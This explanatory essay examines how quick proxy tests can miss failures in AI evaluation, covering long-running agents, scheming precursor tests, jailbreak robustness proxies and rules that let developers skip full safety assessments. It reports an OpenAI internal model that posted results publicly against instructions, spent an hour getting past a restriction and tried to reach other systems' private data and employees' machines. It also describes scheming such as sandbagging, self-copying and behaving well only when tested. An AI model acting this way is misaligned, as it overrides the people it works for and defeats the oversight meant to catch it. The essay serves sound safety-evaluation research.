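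The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that the company would have launched on the score alone, by running live trials on them too. The sample has to be random because a company that audits only the changes it is worried about won't learn how the rest are doing. An audit doesn't have to delay the launch, since most users can get the new version right away while a small group keeps the old one for comparison.

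Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, large offline gains predicted worse results for users. Without audits, the company kept launching about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were wrong, compared with its target of 10%. Checking the live trials of middling changes revealed the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

When the company audited 40% of its launches, it detected the problem in 96% of the simulations, typically after three or four periods. It then resumed live trials on everything. Total wrong launches after the break fell from 59 to 23.

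Auditing 40% of launches would add only about eight live trials per period to the roughly 120 the company was already running. A company that launches very few changes on scores alone would need to audit a larger share of them to learn anything quickly, but the rule would also save it very few trials.

### When the live trial is too short

The rule wouldn't necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update. Its cautious option is a live trial, and OpenAI had already run one with good results.

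Schultzberg treats the live trial as the true measure of a change's effect. That's reasonable for measuring whether customers come back to the support desk within a week. But for emotional reliance that develops over months, a one-week live trial is itself a proxy. The audit sample has the same limit, because it checks the offline score only against the live trial, not against what happens to users later.

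A company could apply the same method to this second link, but it would need both short-term and long-term results for many past changes. OpenAI's five major updates in a year would provide only five data points, even if OpenAI had followed the users of each update for long enough.

A simpler option is to keep a random group of users on the old version for several months. With 500 million weekly users, OpenAI could have formed a comparison group of 500,000 by holding back 0.1%. If a serious harm affected one in 10,000 people on the old version over six months and the new version doubled the risk, there would be about 50 cases in that group and 100 in a group of the same size on the new version. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The company would still have to find the cases, and thumbs-up ratings don't show whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot or stopped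 seeing friends.

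## Long-running AI agents tested on short tasks

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or command line, that works without waiting for a user until it finishes its task or gives up. Some agents now run for hours or days, but many tests of them are much shorter. These short tests are a proxy for a slower test that would give the agent many tasks as long as the ones it will do in practice.

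### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company then let its own staff use the model in a limited, monitored way, and saw unwanted behavior that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

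Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post results only to the company's chat system, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions and submitted them to a public website. It spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction that should have prevented this. In a half-hour test, the model would have appeared to stay within its limits. On another task, it kept trying to get other systems' private solutions after a security control blocked its first attempt.

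OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

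The replay is not a very strong back-test, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these same failures, it doesn't report counts, and the model didn't always try the same thing the second time. One of the "low-severity" misses was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. Several quiet weeks are encouraging, but it's hard to say how encouraging without knowing how many long runs they included.

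### More steps, more chances to fail

A short test can miss a failure simply because it gives the agent fewer chances to fail. Suppose a developer runs an agent 100 times for 50 steps each, where a step is one action, and sees no failures in those 5,000 steps. If every step carries the same independent risk of failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.0006 on that risk, with 95% confidence.

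That sounds tiny, but a single long job might also take 5,000 steps. At a rate of 0.0006, the chance of getting through it without a failure is (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 clean runs are compatible with a 95% chance of failure in one long job. The true risk may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't tell the developer that. More short runs bring the limit down slowly:

| Clean 50-step runs | Highest plausible failure rate per step | Highest plausible chance of failure in one 5,000-step job |
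|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0006 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.000006 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.000002 | 1% |

Thirty thousand short runs contain 1.5 million steps, as many as 300 full-length jobs, and 300 full-length jobs without a failure would also bring the limit down to 1%. So even on the most favorable assumption, short tests don't reduce the total number of steps the agent has to run. They can save time, because a developer can run thousands of them at once.

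Published tests are much shorter than this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected about 2,500 runs that it describes as long-horizon. The runs averaged 28 steps on one benchmark, 33 on another and 10 on a third, and the longest was 200 steps.

Some developers only describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines and offers a few options, whereas a working agent has to find the facts in emails and files and can take almost any action its tools permit. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but if they are right, a developer can't even treat each answer as one clean step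 in the table above.

### When the failure rate rises during a run

The table assumes that step 4,000 is no riskier than step 40, but later steps may be riskier because agents build on their own earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent built on GPT-4, an older model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, since they cause more failed edits.

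Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 3% of its steps, and each step after an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance of turning it into a serious failure. If the agent never corrects itself, about 5% of runs fail in the first ten steps. A developer who assumed that failure rate stayed constant would expect 57% of runs to survive 100 steps, but only 11% would, because early steps are safer while the agent has had little time to make a mistake that can grow. If the agent instead has a 50% chance at each step of noticing and fixing the mistake, 77% of runs survive 100 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches the same general conclusion, that survival over a long run depends mainly on how well the agent recovers.

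Agents can also lose their instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the software around the model usually has it summarize the work so far, then replaces the earlier text with the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary was based on the previous one, so a rule left out of one was also missing from those that followed.

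Two of the models did their tasks about equally well no matter how often the software made them summarize, so a developer watching task scores would have seen nothing wrong. The agents could reread their own files to find out what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped about 6% of users' requests for features but about 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

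An agent may still follow a rule that its summary has dropped. In the program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. Two other experiments tested the link more directly. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke a rule that was fully in view, but after a single summary the violation rate was 30%. There were no violations in the 90 runs where the summary kept the rule, compared with violations in 38% of the 315 runs where it dropped the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0% when summaries kept the limits on the agent's authority and 87% when they left them out.

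A 50-step run that never fills the context window never produces a summary, so adding more such runs would give no information about failures that depend on the summary.

A developer who knows about this mechanism can speed it up, as engineers use heat to speed up physical failures. Salle and colleagues made the software summarize early, so some models summarized 15 to 28 times in a run. *Governance Decay* cut the summary from 300 words to 15, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. These are useful accelerated tests for forgotten rules, but they probably wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI's model would spend an hour looking for a way past a restriction, because that failure has a different mechanism.

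### Steps that are acceptable one at a time

If a company lets an agent make any purchase under $100 without asking, the agent can buy forty items at $90 each and spend $3,600 without breaking the rule. A test that stops after three purchases would not reveal this problem, and a control that checks each purchase separately would approve all forty.

OpenAI describes the same problem in its own model, whose individual steps could look acceptable while leading to a result nobody would have approved, so the new monitor looks at the whole run. Extrapolation fails even more completely here than with forgotten instructions, because a per-step failure rate means little if no single step is a failure. The developer has to run the agent long enough for the whole sequence to occur and then judge the result.

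An action can also become unacceptable partway through a task. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which an agent's permission may expire, or the recipient of a file may change, while the agent is working, so an action that was right on turn 3 can be wrong on turn 12.

### Safety failures at different run lengths

Few experiments have measured whether agents behave unsafely more often as runs get longer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to press an agent to overstep its authority, and another AI model to judge the result. It ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs was 43.3% with the shorter limit and 49.4% with the longer one.

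If the risk had been the same on every turn, ten turns should have produced an unsafe share of about 76%. So the four-turn test caught most of the failures that the longer one did, which favors short tests. Some runs may have ended before the turn limit, though, and some scenarios probably produced failures early while the rest produced hardly any. In the category that Jia and colleagues call long-horizon instability, the unsafe share rose much more, from 62.9% to 80%.

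Asif and colleagues' results look quite different. None of the 16 unsafe runs failed in the first four turns, so a four-turn test would have missed them all. It took until turn 11 for half of them to fail. But the simulated users in that benchmark often start with ordinary requests and build up to the forbidden one, so some of the delay comes from the order of the requests.

In both experiments, someone was pushing the agent to misbehave, whereas OpenAI's model overstepped while pursuing its assigned task. Ten or fifteen turns is also very short compared with 5,000 steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends tests that increase the run length and report how many steps pass before the first violation. This would be much more useful than a single pass rate because it would show whether violations become more common later in a run.

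### What METR's tasks can say about long jobs

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR records how long each task takes skilled people and estimates an agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Few of the 228 tasks in the current suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR therefore can't say much about how an agent would do on a job that would take a person a week.

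Results on shorter tasks would be more useful if they followed a simple law. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human working time), its 50% horizon acts like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

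By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, the table of 5,000-step jobs would be too pessimistic. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support Ord's conclusion, because the tasks differ in more than length.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes about 73% of one-hour tasks. If its hourly failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would complete about 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 33%, nearly all of them easy. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

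Running the same task twice can separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that two runs of a four-hour task both succeed is 33%, the same as the chance that one run of an eight-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that these chances must be equal whenever the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If both four-hour runs succeed more often than one eight-hour run does, the failure rate is rising.

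Zhao applied this to METR's data and could not show a falling rate for any model. In the older data set, the five strongest models all seemed to have a rising rate. In the newer one, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be tested with these data, including that a long task is like a short one continued. Longer tasks might instead be harder for agents than we would expect from the human times. Settling this would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

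METR's curve measures whether the agent finishes the task. An agent can finish a task and still break a rule along the way, as OpenAI's model did when it published its results, so even a perfect forecast of success at 100 hours would not show whether the agent is safe.

### Monitored use as the slow test

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior. It wants developers to combine testing with limited, closely monitored use, and to be ready to pause or roll back a model. Real jobs have the right length and conditions, and they can expose failures nobody thought to test for. The approach worked reasonably well here, since OpenAI found the problems while few people had access and fixed at least some of them before expanding access.

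The objection is that this moves the slow test into real use, where mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public submission, but other participants, including another company's AI model, had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The method was a better way to train a small language model, and its spread hurt nobody. If the model had published private data instead, withdrawing it just as quickly might not have helped.

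A monitor that spots a problem an hour late is enough only if someone can still undo the damage. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, a news report on OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training, quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as models become more capable. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

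Myeloma patients who get a drug before its slow test is finished have at least agreed to it, and their trial has a control group. OpenAI's July account describes a monitor and a way to stop, but it includes no number of runs or failure rate at which the company would widen or withdraw access.

Keeping the agent in the laboratory doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the public submission happened during an internal evaluation, in an environment meant to block outside access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, then further protections for public release. This order makes sense because a full-length run in a well-contained environment can catch some delayed failures before they affect anyone outside. For the later monitoring to provide evidence about the remaining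 risk, OpenAI would also need to report how many long runs it monitored, how long they lasted and how many went wrong.

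## Early-warning tests for scheming in AI models

OpenAI's agent broke rules while working on its assigned task, and a monitor that reads the whole run has a fair chance of noticing that. A model that hid what it was doing would be harder to catch. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines *scheming* as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. For example, a scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking ability so that its developer underestimates the danger.

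They break the risk into three parts:

P(harm from scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

If the first part is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to know the other two. That helps because, according to Balesni and colleagues, the science of showing that a model has the right goals is too young to support a safety argument. So it makes sense to start with what the model can do.

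Scheming also depends on simpler abilities. The model has to reason about itself and its situation and keep track of what other people know. If models acquire these abilities before they can scheme, a test for them gives developers some warning. A direct test of scheming ability can't give that warning, because models fail it until they can scheme.

Here the precursor test is the proxy and the direct test is the slow test. Both are quick to run, but the direct test counts as slow because the ability to scheme may appear only in a later model.

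### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early use of precursor tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, gave GPT-4o 14 tasks. The model was good at answering written questions about other people's beliefs but weak at applying such reasoning while working as an agent. Partly on the basis of these results, Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

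Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which summarizes its findings on each model, reports that in September 2024 a similar set of 14 tasks suggested OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. In December, Apollo used new tests to check for such scheming directly and found that o1-preview's successor, o1, was capable of it.

That is the order developers would hope for, but the evidence covers only three models. One of GPT-4o's 14 tasks was also close to a direct test, since it checked whether the model would follow its developers' wishes only while they were watching.

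### Comparing the two sets of tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (July 2025) examined how well Apollo's precursor tests from May 2024 predicted results on its direct tests from December 2024.

Some precursor tasks require the model to reason about itself. In one, it has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles that word whenever the model writes it. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. Other tasks require it to reason about what someone else knows. For example, it has to order supplies for a gender reveal party without letting the parent learn the baby's sex early.

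In the direct tests, evaluators give the model a goal and then let it discover that its developers or users want something else. The evaluators check whether the model deceives those people or undermines their control to pursue its goal, for example by trying to copy itself to another computer.

Every task had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo ran each evaluation 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rate. With 100 runs, the margin of error on each success rate is at most about 10 percentage points, so the small number of models is a bigger limitation than the number of runs.

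Apollo first compared both sets of scores with a published measure of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 (R² of about 0.67) for the precursor tests and 0.412 (R² of about 0.17) for the direct tests. The second correlation was not statistically significant, but it was just below the usual cutoff, which is about 0.42 for 22 models.

The precursor scores therefore mostly tracked general ability, and a developer could have learned much of the same information from an ordinary benchmark. The direct scores also depended on other factors. Apollo thinks one is propensity, or how inclined a model is to scheme when it can. Differences between the tasks are probably another. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) found that more capable models schemed more often in the same direct tests, but that the rates varied widely from task to task.

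### Looking for a safe threshold

An early-warning test needs a threshold that triggers a response. Apollo wanted to make claims like "no model that averages below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on the direct tests". An exception to such a rule would be a false pass.

Apollo Research tried ten thresholds on the precursor tests and ten on the direct tests, in every combination and at each difficulty level. Some combinations missed few scheming models, but often because they were almost trivial. One of them counted a model as scheming only if it scored above a very high threshold of 0.85 on the direct tests. Many of the more useful combinations, those with a precursor threshold at least as high as the direct one, missed scheming models. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

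A perfect threshold wouldn't have proved much either. Even if all 22 models had scored below the precursor threshold and none had schemed, the 95% upper limit on the share of false passes would be about 13%. Apollo also chose among 100 combinations at each difficulty level after seeing the results. Regulators avoided this problem with the rat studies by recording their predictions first.

If the precursor abilities come first, a model should also score higher on the precursor tests than on the direct ones. This was mostly true for the easy and medium versions but not for the hard ones.

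Apollo's explanation is that the hard precursor tasks often depend on one unusual insight. In the hard version of the email task, the model gets no hint that a filter is changing its words. Models rarely encounter this, so even very capable ones often don't check for it and score zero. The hard direct tests give more guidance, because the model is still told to achieve its goal at all costs. A capable model could therefore fail the hard precursor test and still scheme in the hard direct test. The easy versions give enough hints that the score depends more on whether the model can do the reasoning.

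Apollo also fitted a straight line to predict direct scores from precursor scores. The R² values were low, though predicting easy direct tests from easy precursor tests worked better than predicting medium from medium or hard from hard. Apollo found the easy precursor tests somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or misleading. Even this overstates how useful they would be in a real forecast, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which tests would be predictable.

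### Why a necessary ability can still be a poor predictor

Apollo calls this a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. Apollo considers both sets of tests flawed, especially the direct tests, which mix ability with propensity and so may be a poor measure of ability alone.

Some of the false alarms may occur because a model has all the component abilities, and may even be able to scheme, but doesn't do so in the scheming test. The misses are harder to explain this way. If scheming requires self-reasoning, a model that schemes must be capable of self-reasoning, whatever its propensities. So when a model fails the precursor test and then schemes, either the test failed to detect the ability or scheming doesn't require it.

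The email task suggests how a test could fail to detect an ability. A model might not look for a filter, or it might see the filter but avoid changing it. Either way it scores zero, although it may reason well about itself in situations that call for it.

Apollo Research advises evaluators to try testing directly for the ability they care about before deciding to build a precursor test, and to prefer the direct test when it is possible. It acknowledges that this isn't always the case with current models. The advice matters beyond Apollo's work because AI companies' safety policies often rely on precursor tests to warn of larger risks.

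### A cheap test that ranked models well

Low-compute tests have done much better at predicting how well a model resists attempts to get around its safety training. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared several such tests with a simulated attack that takes much more compute. The best linear correlation was 0.86, and the best rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was 0.97. Another version of the paper gives 0.87 and 0.94.

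Beyer and colleagues tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests. The slow test took an average of 1,731 seconds of computing per request, or about 29 minutes, while the fast ones took between one and five seconds. The fastest sent the request unchanged and recorded whether the model complied. Of the fast tests, it best matched the slow test's ranking of the models, but the relationship between the two tests' scores wasn't close to a straight line, because most models complied with less than 5% of the unchanged requests.

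That is a serious problem for a developer who wants to clear a single model. These invented figures show why:

| Model | Complies in the cheap test | Complies in the expensive test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 100% |

The proxy test ranks the four models in the same order as the full test, so the rank correlation is 1. A developer choosing between the four should pick A. But if the developer will release a model only when fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, the proxy test would be misleading, because A's score of 0.5% is well below the limit while its score on the full test would be far above it.

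The developer could try to use earlier models to work out what score on the expensive test corresponds to 0.5% on the cheap one. But by the rule of three, a score of zero on 300 requests is compatible with any true rate up to about 1%, and the expensive test would clearly separate models within that range. Beyer and colleagues found that the cheapest test needed at least 50 requests to rank models well, and they expect it to need more as models become more resistant.

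Beyer and colleagues had a much easier prediction problem than Apollo. Their low-effort and high-effort tests used the same requests and looked for the same failure, a harmful answer. Apollo used one set of tasks to predict behavior in quite different tasks.

Beyer's models also ranged from some that gave in to almost every simulated attack to others trained to resist. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, and the ranking may be less reliable between two similar versions of one model. In Apollo's hard tests, many models scored zero on both sets, which left little variation to predict. Beyer's models were also all small, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to the largest models.

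### Forecasting other abilities

Precursor tests have also worked for some abilities other than scheming. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple tests of abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, that they thought an agent would need for long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Scores on a test of about ten steps also correlated strongly with scores on many tests that take hundreds.

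This is promising for developers who can't run long tasks on every model. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate strongly even if neither ability depends on the other. When Brown and colleagues used their tests to predict SWE-bench scores, the predictions were correct but had large error bars. Predictions like these might be good enough for deciding which agents to study next, but a developer can't clear a model if the plausible range extends well into dangerous levels of ability.

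Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, avoided the problem of general ability by repeatedly training very small language models with the same settings but different random starting points. Howe wanted to forecast induction, the ability to detect that a sequence has appeared before and predict that it will continue in the same way. The precursor was an internal component that induction needs, which reads the previous word or symbol.

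Across 30 training runs, induction almost always appeared earlier in runs where the precursor appeared earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor typically came 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error had the same correlation but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. A proxy can therefore correlate strongly with an ability's timing and still be useless as an early warning if it changes only once the ability is arriving.

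Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and recorded it before training 20 more models under two new sets of conditions. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of the 20 models.

He also tested his rule on a case designed to make it fail. He created an artificial language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful for reasons other than induction, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The precursor appeared in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of the target behavior.

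For safety, false alarms are less serious than misses, but a developer who gets an alarm from every model will probably stop acting on the alarms. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and he limits its claims to small models and to abilities whose internal precursor is already known. Nobody has identified such a precursor for scheming, so Apollo had to infer the component abilities from models' behavior.

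### Direct tests can mislead too

Apollo sensibly advises measuring scheming directly, but its direct tests are also proxies because they measure behavior in artificial situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes joint work with Apollo that used covert actions "as a proxy for scheming", counting cases where a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Oxford researcher Harry Mayne objects that "scheming requires intent" and that the model has to act of its own accord. By that standard, a model that schemes after being told to pursue its goal at all costs shows that it can scheme, but not that it would do so unprompted.

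Scoring these tests is also difficult. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a 2026 forum post, describes an automatic scorer that read an empty file and recorded a violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 runs affected by this fault, 676 were false positives. The researchers discovered the fault only when they read the transcripts.

A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over, so a pass is weak evidence. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests at the highest rate it had seen. Precursor tests might work better here, since they can detect warning signs in earlier models that are less able to hide them. But a model that recognizes a direct test may also recognize a precursor test and deliberately fail it.

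Dropping the direct tests would also save little, because they are just software. Developers can run both kinds of test on each new model and use the precursors to decide when to strengthen safeguards or build better direct tests. They would need to rely on precursors alone only for a dangerous ability that nobody yet knows how to test directly, and then they would have no direct results to check the precursors against.

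## Rules that let AI developers skip a full safety assessment

A full safety assessment of an AI model is slower and more expensive than Apollo's scheming tests. It can include weeks of work by specialists, tests by outside organizations and experiments with people. Some rules let a developer skip part or all of this work for a model that looks no more dangerous than an earlier one. In these cases, the full assessment is the slow test and the proxy is usually a set of quick benchmarks.

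### The EU's reference-model rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The safety rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require a developer to assess what the code calls systemic risks before releasing a model. These include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and people losing control of the model. The duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions.

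The developer must first work through the ways the new model could cause harm, and must not foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not know of any difference in the models' design, abilities, behavior, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, or have any other good reason to think the risk has risen. Throughout, it must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

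The developer must know the reference model well, which the code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have either gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out on July 10, 2025. An older reference model may therefore never have had a full assessment under the code, and comparing a new model with it shows at most that the new model is about as risky as one people were already using.

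The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the safety rules, shows what a developer may skip for a qualifying model:

| Duty | Other models | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
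| A new report to the regulator every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| A public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| The developer's own tests, risk estimates and first report | Required | Required |

The exemption mostly removes scrutiny by outsiders. The developer still has to run its own evaluations, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them.

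The developer also judges whether its own model qualifies. It must justify that judgment in its report to the EU's AI Office, but the report is due only when the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. A drug company, by contrast, should consult regulators before skipping the two-year rat study.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. By then a new version may have replaced the model.

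The rule makes most sense for models that a company trains together. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small models in Anthropic's range. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, Sonnet is a good candidate for the lighter duties. A smaller model from the same family usually has the same abilities in a weaker form, which is a better reason to expect no new danger than a benchmark score alone.

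### A model that works ten times as long

Suppose an older model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and its successor can complete half of the tasks that take 20 hours. The developer compares them on 200 tasks of about three minutes each. If each model's chance of failing stays the same from minute to minute, the older one will complete 98.3% of these short tasks and the newer one 99.8%. The older model will therefore fail about three or four tasks and the newer one none or one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

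The newer model's advantage might also come from something that a three-minute task never uses, such as better summaries of its earlier work. The two scores would then be the same no matter how many short tasks the developer ran.

The new model therefore meets the benchmark condition. A set of 20-hour tasks would reveal the difference, but it would take too long to count as a lightweight benchmark.

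The other conditions could still disqualify the model. The code lists working autonomously and planning over long periods as possible sources of risk. A developer who knows about the tenfold increase should foresee new kinds of harm, such as an agent that spends hours looking for a way past a restriction, as OpenAI's internal model did. The developer would struggle to argue that the increase made no material difference.

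But the developer has to know about the increase or have reason to suspect it. A company that trained the model for long tasks, or advertises it for them, obviously does, but one that has run only short tests may not. The required safety margin doesn't help much, because allowing three points of error instead of one on a three-minute test gives no information about how the model behaves in the fifteenth hour of work.

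The developer's own evaluations might reveal the difference, since they must include open-ended testing and reflect the model's expected use. If they reveal it, the model loses its exemption before release. The rule would be more reliable if it required at least one comparison at the longest run length the developer will allow in practice.

Small increases can also add up. It isn't clear from the code whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the next reference. If it can, and each model works 25% longer than the last, the tenth successor will work about nine times as long as the original. Comparing every new model with the last one that had a full assessment would prevent this.

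The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the code will be reviewed at least every two years, and a review could settle the point.

### What triggers a fuller assessment at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies also have their own rules for deciding which models need closer study. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies that METR studied for the original 2024 version used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. The policies committed the companies to testing whether their models were approaching these thresholds.

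The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, describes two stages of testing. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations that it can repeat cheaply on many models, and it decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model reaches those scores, OpenAI can order a deeper study, which might involve expert red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory experiments.

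Quick tests are a sensible way to choose which models to study closely. But OpenAI also uses them to clear models for sale, since a model that scores below the warning level may skip the deeper study. To learn how often dangerous models score below that level, OpenAI would have to give the deeper study to some models that raised no warning.

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a more explicit trigger. The company used a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in the risky subjects showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also met the standard if six months of improvements in training and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.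 If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, although a senior official could still order it.

Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, a series of small increases would eventually trigger a new assessment. The six-month limit also helps with delayed failures because it doesn't depend on benchmark results. The hypothetical model above might not show a fourfold increase on short tests, but it would still get a full assessment within about six months. Customers might have been using it for most of that time, however. A dangerous ability could also appear after a threefold increase, which would not trigger an assessment.

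Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, requires Anthropic to make an overall argument about risk and relies less on a single numerical trigger. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and safeguards together. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap that describes its planned safety work.

An overall argument can include evidence that no benchmark measures, such as odd behavior that staff noticed while using a model, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They could at least ask whether a model had exceeded the fourfold limit. There is more room to disagree about whether a new model changes the overall picture.

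### The dispute over testing time

A developer can also weaken a full assessment by giving people less time to do it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, instead of the months they had previously had. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that testing had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, instead of the version it released.

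OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

Automation is a reasonable argument for shorter testing when a computer can run the tests. If software can complete in two days what used to take staff two months, the company loses nothing by finishing sooner. The argument doesn't apply to problems that people discover only after using a model for weeks. The GPT-4 tester's account is one anecdote, but it describes the kind of problem that a few days of testing would miss.

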